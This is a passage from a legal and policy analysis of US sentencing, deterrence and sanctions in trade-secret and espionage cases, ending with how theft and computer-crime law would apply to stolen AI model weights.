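| $9.5 million | $15 million | 20 |
| $25 million | $35 million | 22 |
| $550 million | $750 million | 30 |

Judges generally apply the Guidelines in force on the day of sentencing, as ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News* explains, so a thief can benefit from the new table even for a theft committed years ago. Zheng's loss would still add 14 levels. Both of Myers's figures for the C-17 manuals would now add 14 levels instead of 16, and the argument over $27,200 would not matter.

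The Commission had considered removing half of the table's 16 steps, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, but it declined to go that far. With fewer steps, lawyers would have had less reason to fight over small differences in value, though each remaining threshold would have mattered more.

### Two calculations for the same theft

Peter Williams, the executive who sold exploit components to a Russian broker, admitted causing a loss of $35 million and received 87 months in prison. The first column of figures below is a reconstruction of his sentencing range, not the court's calculation, and uses the loss table in force when the judge sentenced him in February 2026. The second applies the new table to a loss of exactly $35 million. The third shows what the range would be if prosecutors had charged the same conduct as an illegal export under the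 Arms Export Control Act (AECA) and the components were on the Munitions List, which nobody established in his case.

| Step | Theft, old loss table | Theft, new loss table | Arms export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Loss of $35 million | +22 | +20 | – |
| Secret sent abroad | +2 | +2 | – |
| Sophisticated methods | +2 | +2 | – |
| Abuse of a position of trust | +2 | +2 | +2 |
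| Guilty plea | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| No criminal record | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | **29** | **27** | **23** |
| **Range in months** | **87–108** | **70–87** | **46–57** |

The reconstruction fits the known facts well. Prosecutors asked for nine years, or 108 months, the top of the range in the first column, and the judge imposed the bottom. The individual steps are less certain than the total. For example, leaving out both the addition for sophisticated methods and the reduction for having no criminal record would give the same total.

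If the judge had found that Williams knew his sales would benefit the Russian government, sending secrets abroad would have added four levels instead of two, and the range would have been 108 to 135 months. Prosecutors asked for 108 months anyway.

The export charge has twice the maximum prison term of trade-secret theft, yet here it produces a much lower range. Its starting level is high but doesn't depend on the value of the stolen technology. For less valuable secrets, the export charge produces the higher range. If a thief sends a drawing worth $100,000 abroad, the theft guideline gives level 14, or 15 to 21 months, before other adjustments, while the export guideline gives 63 to 78 months. Under the new table, the two guidelines give the same level for losses above $5 million and up to $15 million, and the theft guideline gives a higher level for larger losses.

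A prosecutor who wants a long sentence for the theft of an unclassified drawing with little commercial value should therefore prefer the export charge, if there is proof of an export. For a very valuable secret, the theft charge may bring a longer sentence and is often easier to prove. Its weak point is the valuation, which a defendant can dispute even after pleading guilty unless the plea agreement settles it, as Williams's did at $35 million.

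Chenguang Gong also accepted in his plea agreement that the intended loss from his theft of missile-sensor files exceeded $3.5 million. This added 18 offense levels under the old loss table. With three levels off for pleading guilty and no other adjustments, the sentencing range would have been 37 to 46 months. The Justice Department announced that he received 46 months and a $100,000 fine.

### Ding's year less a day

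Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, had gone to trial and not agreed to any figure. Judge Chhabria had to sentence him only for the seven remaining counts of trade-secret theft. His lawyers argued for a sentencing range of zero to six months and asked for three months of home confinement with no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

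Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show that Ding had intended one. They cited Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup off the ground. Their argument did not depend on Zheng's claim that intended loss does not count.

The argument is only partly convincing. The Guidelines count intended harm even if it was unlikely or impossible, so incompetence does not by itself reduce the loss. But incompetence can be evidence of what the thief intended. A man with no workable plan to compete with Google may not have meant to take any particular amount of business from it.

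On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. The prison term was about twice the top of the range the defense had proposed, but a loss valued at more than $25 million would have produced a range starting at 78 months, even without additions for sending secrets abroad or using sophisticated methods.

Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, but he may not have found a loss of that size under the Guidelines. Restitution can cover some of what a victim spends helping investigators, which does not count toward the loss. Gong's restitution was only $77,408, although the agreed loss in his case was more than $3.5 million.

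Press reports conflict on Ding's fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. One figure probably has a misplaced zero. The lower one is somewhat more likely because Miller writes for a specialist legal news service and reported the sentence the same day, but only the court's judgment could confirm the amount.

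### Whether acquittals reduced the sentences

Until November 2024, judges could increase a defendant's sentencing range for conduct a jury had acquitted him of, if they thought it more likely than not that he had done it. Since then, the Guidelines have excluded such conduct from the calculation if the acquittal was in federal court, unless the conduct also helps establish a crime he was convicted of.

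The clearest example of the issue came before the change. Haoyang Yu had worked for Analog Devices, a semiconductor company. After a month-long trial in 2022, a jury convicted him of possessing the stolen design of one microchip, which had aerospace and defense uses, and acquitted him of other charges. Prosecutors asked for 27 months and a $250,000 fine, arguing that he had stolen an "enormous IP cache" worth millions of dollars. Judge Young objected that this sentence "would include acquitted conduct", according to LexObserver's *Lexington residents outraged at sentencing in trade secrets case marred by bias* (2023). He gave Yu six months and a $55,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Engineer Sentenced for Possessing Stolen Semiconductor Trade Secret*.

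The new rule probably made little difference to Ding. His uploads were the basis of the theft convictions as well as the espionage counts, so Chhabria could still consider them. Prosecutors might have argued that the four levels for benefiting a foreign government still applied, but Chhabria had already found the evidence for this badly lacking.

The rule would not have helped Zheng much either. The jury failed to agree on most of his other counts, which is not the same as acquitting him, and the judge calculated the loss from the conspiracy the jury had convicted him of.

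### The sentences compared

| Defendant | Main convictions | Trial or plea | Prison term in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowadia | Espionage; arms export | Trial | 384 |
| Mak | Attempted arms export; acting as a foreign agent | Trial | 293 |
| Wei | Espionage; arms export | Trial | 200 |
| Chung | Economic espionage; acting as a foreign agent | Trial | 188 |
| Williams | Theft of trade secrets | Plea | 87 |
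| Shih | Dual-use export; other offenses | Trial | 85 |
| Gong | Theft of trade secrets | Plea | 46 |
| Su Bin | Conspiracy to hack and to export arms data | Plea | 46 |
| Zheng | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | Trial | 24 |
| Shi | Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | Trial | 16 |
| Ding | Theft of trade secrets | Trial | 12, less a day |
| Yu | Possession of a stolen trade secret | Trial | 6 |

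Sentences for arms exports can be longer than Mak's. Rami Ghanem, an arms broker, received 360 months, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2025. That is ten years more than a single AECA count allows, so the sentence had to rest on several counts. Ghanem dealt in actual weapons, so his sentence is a poor guide to what an engineer would get for emailing a drawing.

The four longest terms in the table went to people who, courts found, had worked for Chinese officials or given them defense information. Sentence length was less closely tied to the formal charge. Mak, the naval engineer, and Chung, the Boeing engineer, were not convicted of espionage under section 793 or 794, but their sentences were about as long as Wei's.

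Mak's 293-month sentence is particularly hard to explain by the arms-export guideline. That guideline starts at level 26, which gives 63 to 78 months, while 293 months is the top of the range for level 38. The likely explanation is his conviction for acting as a foreign agent. That crime has no guideline of its own, so a judge has to apply the closest one. In Chung's case, Judge Carney applied the guideline for gathering defense information, which starts at level 30 even if none of the information is Top Secret. Carney had also presided over Mak's trial and may have reasoned similarly. If so, the foreign-agent charge lengthened Mak's sentence more than the export counts did.

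Su Bin is the exception. He worked directly with Chinese military officers and helped them steal data on three major aircraft, but his sentence was less than a quarter as long as Chung's. He pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count, which capped his sentence at 60 months whatever the Guidelines recommended.

The size of the loss explains part of the difference in sentences among the defendants without a proven relationship with foreign officials. Williams's case involved by far the largest loss, and he received the longest sentence. The judges' own views explain much of the rest. Zheng and Shi were both sentenced below their ranges, Zheng by 39 months.

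The cases in this table cannot show whether going to trial leads to a longer sentence. Defendants who went to trial received both the four longest sentences and the four shortest. The three who pleaded guilty received sentences in the middle, but their thefts differed too much from the others for a fair comparison. The twelve cases were also selected from prominent ones, and judges decided them over 18 years under several editions of the Guidelines.

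The table also cannot show how much a different charge would have changed anyone's sentence, because prosecutors choose charges according to the evidence. Someone convicted of espionage has usually done something worse, or left better proof of it, than someone convicted of trade-secret theft. Shih's case comes closest to an experiment, since the same court sentenced him twice for the same conduct. The first time, without the export conviction that the trial judge had set aside, his sentencing range was 46 to 57 months and he received 63. After the Ninth Circuit restored that conviction, the range roughly doubled, to 97 to 120 months, but his new sentence was 85 months, only about a third longer than the first.

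## Whether the prosecutions deter

Judges and prosecutors often justify prison sentences as a warning to others. When Judge Carney sentenced Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung to almost 16 years in 2010, he said he hoped to send China a message: "Stop sending your spies here," according to OC Weekly's *Appellate Court Upholds That Dongfan Chung, An Orange County Aerospace Engineer*. In 2020, prosecutors cited deterrence when they asked for prison time for Anthony Levandowski, who had stolen Google's self-driving car trade secrets as he left for Uber. The judge gave him 18 months, Fortune (2020) reported. After a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding, US attorney Craig Missakian said the jury had "delivered a clear message" that such theft would not go unpunished, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

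The two later warnings soon lost some of their force. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he began serving his sentence. Ding received less than a year in prison after the judge threw out half of the convictions Missakian had celebrated. The Justice Department is appealing that ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

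These warnings are also meant for different people. A missile engineer who lives in the United States could lose her job, her clearance and her freedom. A foreign company that buys her drawing mainly risks money, and only if American authorities can reach its assets or customers. An intelligence service that recruits her risks little unless one of its officers travels to a country that will arrest him.

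### How likely an insider is to be caught

Criminologists broadly agree that the risk of being caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence does. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more convincing evidence that the risk of capture deters crime than that longer sentences do. The National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) concluded that making long sentences longer has a modest deterrent effect at best. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's 2017 review of the economic research found that crime falls fairly reliably when there are more police but responds much less clearly to harsher punishment.

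The chance of being caught seems to deter people more than the length of the sentence, partly because arrest does harm of its own. An engineer whom the FBI arrests will probably lose her career whether the judge gives her two years or ten. The last years of a long sentence are also far in the future, and people tend to give distant punishment little weight. Suppose one thief faces a 5 percent chance of serving ten years, and another a 20 percent chance of serving two and a half. The expected prison time is six months for both, but the research suggests that the second thief is more likely to be deterred.

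This research mostly concerns ordinary crimes such as burglary, so it applies only partly to someone who plans a theft for months. An engineer has more to lose than most burglars and more time to think about it, which should make her more sensitive to the risk of being caught and to the sentence. But she may know her employer's security well enough to believe she can get around it, and a foreign buyer may offer her several years' salary.

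Some of the thieves in these cases carried on even though they knew they might be caught. Peter Williams, for example, kept dealing with his Russian buyer after an FBI interview. Such examples are weak evidence that prosecution fails to deter, because people who considered stealing and decided against it don't appear in court records.

Chung's case shows how low the risk of capture can be. He began sending material to Chinese officials in the 1980s, and agents did not search his house until 2006. OC Weekly observed that he might never have been caught if the FBI had not been investigating Chi Mak, the naval engineer. A colleague who read about the case could reasonably have been alarmed by the 16-year sentence or reassured that Chung had gone uncaught for two decades.

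If the research on ordinary crime is a fair guide, employers can do more than judges to deter insiders. A company that records every large download and questions the employee the next morning raises the risk of being caught. It can also stop the theft before the files leave the country. The prospect of prosecution still matters, because an employee who expects only to be fired may decide that a large payment is worth losing the job.

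Apart from any deterrent effect, prison and a criminal record prevent some thefts by keeping offenders away from sensitive files. Chung could not take more documents from Boeing while he was in prison, and no cleared contractor is likely to hire Williams again. This benefit is fairly certain, but it is limited to the people convicted, and it is smaller than it looks because an employee who has been caught and fired has already lost access to the company's files.

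### What the case statistics can show

The best-known data come from Andrew Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar who worked with the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim 2017) covers a random sample of 136 cases, with 187 defendants, under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) from 1997 to 2015. Kim coded the cases from public court records. The *Cardozo Law Review* version followed in 2018. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021) extended the study to all 190 EEA cases from 1996 to 2020, with 276 defendants.

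That is about eight cases a year nationwide, including thefts with no connection to defense or to any foreign government. Without knowing how many thefts took place, nobody can say what share of the thieves were prosecuted, though eight cases a year seems low for an economy with so many valuable secrets.

A change in the number of cases does not show whether deterrence is working. Suppose 100 engineers steal drawings one year and the authorities catch and prosecute ten of them. If deterrence halves the number of thieves the next year, but better monitoring helps the authorities catch 30 percent of them, prosecutions rise to fifteen. Policy changes also affect the count, because the FBI finds more cases of the kind it is looking for. Lewis's (2021) commentary on Kim's data, *What We Know—and Know We Don't Know—About Economic Espionage and Being 'Chinese'*, stressed how much remains unknown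 about the scale of the threat from China.

To estimate how much theft prosecutions prevent, researchers would need a measure of theft that does not depend on prosecutions. They could, for example, survey companies about their losses before and after a well-publicized conviction. But companies cannot report thefts they have not noticed, and they may prefer not to disclose the ones they have.

Kim's data are more useful for showing whom prosecutors charged. In the first study, people of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of defendants before 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. Those convicted received average sentences of 25 months, compared with 11 months for convicted defendants with Western names. Twenty-one percent of the defendants of Chinese descent were never found guilty of espionage or any other serious crime, about twice the rate for those with Western names. In the larger study, Asian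 defendants' prison terms were again about twice as long, and the Justice Department was much more likely to publicize a case when the defendant had an Asian name, according to the Committee of 100.

The difference in sentences is weak evidence of bias by itself, because people convicted of stealing for a foreign government face longer guideline ranges and a few extreme cases can distort an average. One sentence as long as Chung's 188 months would raise the average for fifty defendants by more than three months. The difference in failed cases is harder to explain this way, because a prosecutor who applied the same standard of proof to everyone would expect similar failure rates. Even so, espionage charges are harder to prove than ordinary theft, and a collapsed case does not always mean the defendant was innocent.

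James Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, criticized Kim's methods and argued that nationality explains the pattern better than ethnicity. Kim classified defendants largely by name, so an American-born engineer named Chen would be counted in the same group as a Chinese citizen named Chen. The distinction matters because a foreign government can put more pressure on its own citizens, especially if their families still live in the country. Even if Mulvenon is right, investigators may still have been unfair to the Americans whose names put them in that group.

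### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to give priority to countering Chinese economic espionage and other threats to national security. It ended the program in February 2022. Economic Espionage Act charges made up only part of its work, and from 2019 it largely targeted academic researchers, according to MIT Technology Review. Prosecutors charged many of them with grant fraud or with lying about their ties to China.

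In December 2021 the magazine published its own count of the program's cases, based on court records and the department's announcements. It listed 77 cases against about 150 defendants. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, and only about a quarter of the cases included an EEA charge. The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were awaiting trial or living abroad. The small share of EEA charges is more significant, because the department had presented the program as a response to economic espionage.

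The academic cases had an even weaker connection to stolen secrets. Rowe noted in the *William & Mary Law Review* in 2023 that prosecutors had not charged any of the professors with economic espionage, although people called them spies, and that almost all of them had been convicted of some crime. Convictions for hiding a foreign contract may persuade professors to fill in their disclosure forms more carefully, but they are little evidence of whether an engineer at a missile company will copy a drawing.

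### An intelligence officer who left home

Foreign intelligence officers are usually safe from American prosecutors as long as they stay at home. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was seeking GE Aviation's designs for an engine fan, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet one of the company's engineers. The engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu. He became the first Chinese spy extradited to the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024).

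A jury convicted Xu in 2021 of attempt and conspiracy to commit both EEA offenses, and in November 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years. In November 2024 President Biden commuted the sentences of Xu and two other Chinese nationals to secure the release of three Americans from China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. Xu had served about a third of his sentence, counting from his arrest. He had recruited one of the other two, Ji Chaoqun, and directed his work in the United States.

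AP (2024) reported that the Chinese government said the United States had been holding Chinese citizens for "political purposes". The warrant published by the Justice Department (2024) allows Xu's original sentence to be reinstated, but that threat matters only if he comes within reach of an American court again.

The case probably made Chinese officers more careful about where they travel. That makes their work harder, because it is difficult to win an engineer's trust, or inspect what she has brought, without meeting her. But officers can also recruit online. In February 2022, about three months after the verdict against Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer used social media to approach Jinchao Wei, the sailor who later sold ship manuals. Neither Carney's message nor Xu's conviction had stopped China from recruiting, though China might have recruited more people without them.

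Exchanging Xu for three Americans weakens the deterrent further, because a Chinese officer who knows that Beijing brought Xu home has less reason to fear a 20-year sentence. The exchange also rewarded Beijing for detaining Americans. Biden may still have been right to make it, since the three had spent years in Chinese prisons and it is uncertain whether keeping Xu in prison would have deterred anyone else.

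### A buyer that outlasted the prosecution

Foreign companies create much of the demand for stolen technology, so severely punishing one of them might deter more theft than convicting another engineer. The Justice Department tried this with the Pangang Group, the Chinese state-owned business to which the consultant Walter Liew sold DuPont's process for making white pigment.

According to the indictment, Liew signed contracts worth roughly $28 million with Pangang companies between 1998 and 2011, and the companies used what he supplied to design production lines in China. Prosecutors charged Pangang in 2012, the first time they had used the EEA against a company owned by the Chinese government.

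Prosecutors then spent years trying to deliver the summons. The federal rules at the time did not clearly provide for serving a foreign company without an American office, and the judge repeatedly ruled that delivering the papers to a U.S. affiliate was not enough. Partly because of this case, the rules changed in 2016 to let prosecutors serve such companies in other ways.

Pangang next argued that it was immune from prosecution as part of the Chinese state. The Ninth Circuit rejected one version of the argument in 2021 and another in 2025. The immunity law, unlike the EEA, requires the state to own a majority of the company directly. The 2021 ruling went against Pangang because China owned it through other companies. A state-owned buyer's ties to its government can therefore support an economic espionage charge without giving the buyer immunity.

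The trial finally began on July 7, 2026. Six days later, prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, meaning they can never bring the same charges again, and she agreed that day. Sidley noted that prosecutors gave no reason. The firm pointed to how hard it is to prove decades-old conduct in another country. That explanation is plausible, but prosecutors had known about the problem for years.

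Liew received a 15-year prison sentence for selling the process, while the companies that paid him went unpunished. A foreign executive could reasonably conclude that the seller bears most of the risk in such a deal. The immunity rulings remain binding in the Ninth Circuit and will help prosecutors in a later case, but they do little to deter a company that sees how Liew's case ended.

The experience of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, suggests that losing access to American suppliers can hurt a company more than an indictment. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which required American firms to get a license before selling it equipment. Its suppliers of chipmaking machines withdrew, and its plans to produce memory chips stalled. The criminal case came to trial years later and ended in an acquittal.

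### Sanctions without a trial

Congress created a more direct way to punish buyers in the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on January 5, 2023. One of its sponsors wanted to "deter these predatory practices by imposing high costs", according to Cleary Trade Watch (2023). The government used this law against Williams's buyer without having to convince a jury.

The Act reaches further than that case suggests. Under the U.S. Code, it covers thefts that threaten foreign policy or the economy as well as national security, and people who "knowingly" benefit from a theft include those who should have known. It also covers anyone who gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support, and the provision on support does not mention knowledge. The Act extends to companies that the thief or supporter controls, and to the chief executive and directors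 of any foreign company involved.

The President must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on such a company, unless he decides a waiver is in the national interest. The Act also freezes individuals' property in the United States and bars them from entering the country. American firms and banks that break the restrictions face penalties too, so the sanctions can affect a company that has never appeared in an American court.

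The government first used the Act on February 24, 2026, against Sergey Zelenyuk, his Russian firm Operation Zero, and a company he set up in the United Arab Emirates. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), the government froze the two companies' American property, restricted their loans, foreign exchange and bank transfers, and barred Americans from making significant investments in them.

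King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) pointed out that the government had sanctioned brokers who resold the secrets but did not steal them. This makes sense as deterrence, since Williams would have earned nothing without a buyer. But a St. Petersburg broker whose customers include the Russian government may not need American banks. The State Department also thought that Zelenyuk had founded the Emirati company partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts, which would mean he already had experience evading sanctions.

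On October 19, 2026, the government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding: his company, Zhisuan; the investment firm MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake; and three entities related to MiraclePlus. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a blog that reproduces the Treasury Department's notices, lists the same five measures for the MiraclePlus funds as for Operation Zero. The Act also allows the government to use the Entity List, which had badly damaged Jinhua, but neither announcement included it.

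Deterrence is more likely to work on MiraclePlus than on Operation Zero, because a venture capital firm may want American investors and its startups may want American customers. Other Chinese investors now have a reason to ask a founder from Google where his technology came from. A license allows people to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and the three related entities until January 19, 2027, but not with Zhisuan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

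The evidence against MiraclePlus is much weaker than a criminal court would require. EconoTimes noted that the State Department had not found that the firm took any of Google's material. Ding joined its program only after his last upload in April 2023, so its money could not have paid for the copying. The government could answer that he still had the files and was promising to rebuild Google's platform, and that investing in such a company supports the theft whether or not the investor knows about it. That reading of the statute is defensible, but it means an investor can be punished for failing to investigate a founder properly.

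Before the government used the Act, Law360 asked whether sanctions would require a court's finding of theft. The text does not require one. In both cases, however, a criminal court had already convicted the thief, and the government may find it harder to defend a designation based only on its own claim of theft.

The Act has other limits. It covers only thefts since January 5, 2023, which excludes Pangang's purchases from Liew, and it expires in January 2030. It cannot block imports of goods, so a foreign company that used a stolen process to make pigment could still ship it to American customers, though restrictions on the company's banking would make this harder. Foreign governments can also retaliate. China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", ABC News reported.

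It is too early to tell whether the sanctions have changed any buyer's behavior. The first sanctions came more than three years after the Act became law, so for most of that time buyers had little reason to expect them.

### People who stole nothing

Prosecutions can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology expert at the University of Tennessee, refused to spy for the United States when the FBI asked him to, and the bureau then watched him for two years. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding NASA by hiding his work with a Beijing university, and Tennessee cut ties with him soon after he was charged. The jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021. That September, Judge Varlan acquitted Hu on every count, having found no evidence that he meant to deceive NASA, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*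 (2021).

Hu was one of at least 16 academic scientists arrested under the China Initiative, and by the time of his acquittal the Justice Department had dropped charges in several other cases. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

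Those percentages probably overstate the fear among Chinese American scientists as a whole, because worried people have more reason to answer such a survey. People who consider leaving may also decide to stay. But the problem can matter even if it is smaller than the survey suggests. A scientist who moves to China takes along years of training and experience, and no trade-secret law prevents that. If fear of prosecution drives out many such people, the prosecutions could help China's research more than some of the thefts they were meant to stop.

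The Justice Department accepted part of this criticism. Matthew Olsen, who headed its National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said his review had not found that bias influenced the department's decisions, but he acknowledged that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard for people with ties to China. He maintained that the threat from the Chinese government was real, and moved the work into a broader program that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

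Requiring better evidence of intent before charging an academic would answer the complaint about weak cases, which changing the name does not. This would do little to weaken deterrence, since the engineers most likely to steal weapons technology work for contractors, and in those cases prosecutors have usually had copied files or payment records to show a jury. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian research organization, reached a similar view about immigration after estimating the costs and benefits. It found that the danger from foreign-born spies justified continuing to exclude suspected spies under existing law, but was too small to justify a ban on travel and immigration from China.

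## Whether trade-secret and computer-crime law reach stolen model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. To produce them, a developer pays for computing power, collects and processes data, and improves its training methods. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the federal government could respond to AI threats, argues that weights need special protection because they combine the results of all this work, and because a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. The thief would still need suitable chips and software, but a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

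Consider four ways of stealing the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence:

- An engineer at the developer takes them to a rival startup that has hired her.
- An engineer passes them to a foreign intelligence service.
- Hackers working for a foreign state copy them over the internet from their own country.
- An engineer publishes them online because she believes that no company should control such a model alone.

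The table shows which charges would probably fit if the developer had kept the weights secret.

| Theft | Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) | Computer fraud | Wire fraud | Stolen property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to rival startup | Yes | Only with a foreign state behind the startup | Only if she got past an access barrier | Probably | Only if she took a physical object |
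| Employee to foreign intelligence | Yes, if she was paid | Yes | Only if she got past an access barrier | Probably | Only if she took a physical object |
| Foreign state hackers | If they meant someone to gain economically | Yes, if part of the crime took place in the United States | Yes | Probably | No |
| Employee publishes online | Doubtful | Arguable | Only if she got past an access barrier | Arguable | Only if she took a physical object |

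### Weights as a trade secret

The U.S. Code defines a trade secret to include "all forms and types" of scientific and technical information, however stored, and specifically mentions programs and codes, so weights easily fit the definition. Copyright is less certain to protect them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) compares weights to AI-generated images because both come from a partly automatic and highly random process. The Copyright Office has refused to protect such images for lack of a human author, which trade-secret law does not require.

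Courts hearing AI cases want to know exactly what is secret, why secrecy makes it valuable and how the defendant got it, according to an article published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Identifying the secret is easier than usual with weights, because they are one definite list of numbers and an expert can check whether the defendant's copy matches it. Prosecutors had to sort the documents that Linwei Ding took from Google into seven categories. The main complication arises when the developer built its model by further training someone else's published model. The defense could then argue that much of the file was public, and prosecutors would have to show that the developer's changes were valuable in themselves.

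A defense lawyer would do better to attack the developer's security. A developer can train a model in one well-guarded data center, but the copies that serve customers are harder to protect. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, describes developers running unchanged copies of a model in many places, on rented chips and in shared data centers. If hundreds of employees could also download the file without anyone noticing, the lawyer could argue that the company did not take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Prosecutors would answer that the law does not require perfect security, and that a developer may share weights with a cloud company under a confidentiality agreement, as a missile maker shares drawings with subcontractors. They would probably win unless the developer had been careless by the standards of its industry.

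Prosecutors are unlikely to have trouble showing that stolen weights have economic value. *CloakLM* points out that a competitor with stolen weights can adapt the model or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. The defense could argue that an old model was worthless because better ones were free to download, but prosecutors would need to show only that the weights had some potential value because they were secret.

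### Weights that the developer never sells

Section 1832 applies only if the secret relates to a product or service used in commerce or intended for such use. Many developers keep the weights on their own or rented computers and sell only access to the model. The earlier wording, which led to the release of Goldman Sachs programmer Sergey Aleynikov, would have let a defendant argue that such weights were not part of any product on the market. The current wording covers them because they are used to provide a service to customers in many states.

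A model that only the developer's own researchers use is a harder case. The defense could say that a research tool is neither a product nor a service in commerce. Prosecutors would reply that the secret only has to be "related to" a product or service, and that the tool helps to design models the company sells. They should succeed if they can name a product the tool helped to build, or show that the company planned to release the model itself. Section 1831 does not mention commerce, so prosecutors would not need to make this argument if the thief meant to help a foreign government.

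### Whether anyone was meant to profit

The engineer who joins the startup clearly intends to benefit someone other than the owner economically. So does a spy who sells the weights, because she is paid. Prosecutors would have more trouble using section 1832 against an unpaid spy, or against state hackers who want the model only for military planning. The section would apply if the hackers meant to pass the weights to their country's AI companies.

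The engineer who publishes the weights knows that strangers will make money from them, but that knowledge may not be enough to convict her under 18 U.S.C. § 1832. Knowing that the theft will injure the owner satisfies the section's injury requirement. But the thief must also act "with intent to convert" the secret to someone else's economic gain, and knowledge is not listed as an alternative to that intent. Her lawyer would argue that Congress chose this wording deliberately and that foreseeing a stranger's profit is not the same as intending it.

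Prosecutors could answer that the benefit can go to "anyone other than the owner", which is broad enough to include the public. If she wrote that startups should build businesses on the model, prosecutors could show that she wanted other people to profit. The defense would have the better argument if she wrote only that citizens had a right to examine a dangerous system.

Calling herself a whistleblower would not protect her if she posted the model on a public website. The law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or who files it in court under seal.

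### Whether a foreign government was meant to benefit

Section 1831 fits the spy best, whether she acts for money or out of loyalty. Her most promising defense is that the officer posed as a businessman and she believed him. The section does not cover the rival startup's new engineer unless a foreign state substantially sponsors or controls the startup, or the engineer knows the theft will otherwise benefit a foreign state.

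State hackers clearly intend to benefit their government, but they are foreigners acting abroad, so the EEA applies to them only if part of the crime took place in the United States. Copying files from a server in Virginia should qualify, although a defense lawyer could argue that the hacker acted only in another country. If the hackers copied the weights from a data center in Norway without using any American computer, prosecutors might have no EEA charge, even if an American company owned the weights.

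The engineer who publishes the weights could be guilty under section 1831 even if section 1832 does not cover her. It is enough that she knew a foreign government would benefit, and the benefit need not be economic. A frontier model is far more useful than a single missile drawing to almost any government with the chips to run it, and prosecutors could argue that she must have known foreign agencies would download it. She would reply that this reading turns almost every leak of valuable technology into espionage, and that Congress is unlikely to have meant that in a law about stealing for foreign powers. The text favors prosecutors, but they would be asking a jury to convict someone of economic espionage who had no contact with any government. A senior Justice Department official would also have to approve the charge.

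### Computer fraud and employees with access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. The basic offense carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years in cases including those where the information is worth more than $5,000 or the offender acted for financial gain, so any theft of frontier weights would qualify.

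The Act clearly covers hackers who break in. It also covers computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. Prosecutors could therefore use it for the break-in at the Norwegian data center if the center served American customers.

The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* makes employees harder to charge with computer crimes. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the test is whether users reach a part of the system that is closed to them, not whether they have an improper purpose. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights therefore does not exceed her authorized access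 by copying them, even if she plans to give them to a spy.

An employee violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if she borrows a colleague's password to open a folder that is closed to her. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to get protected records.

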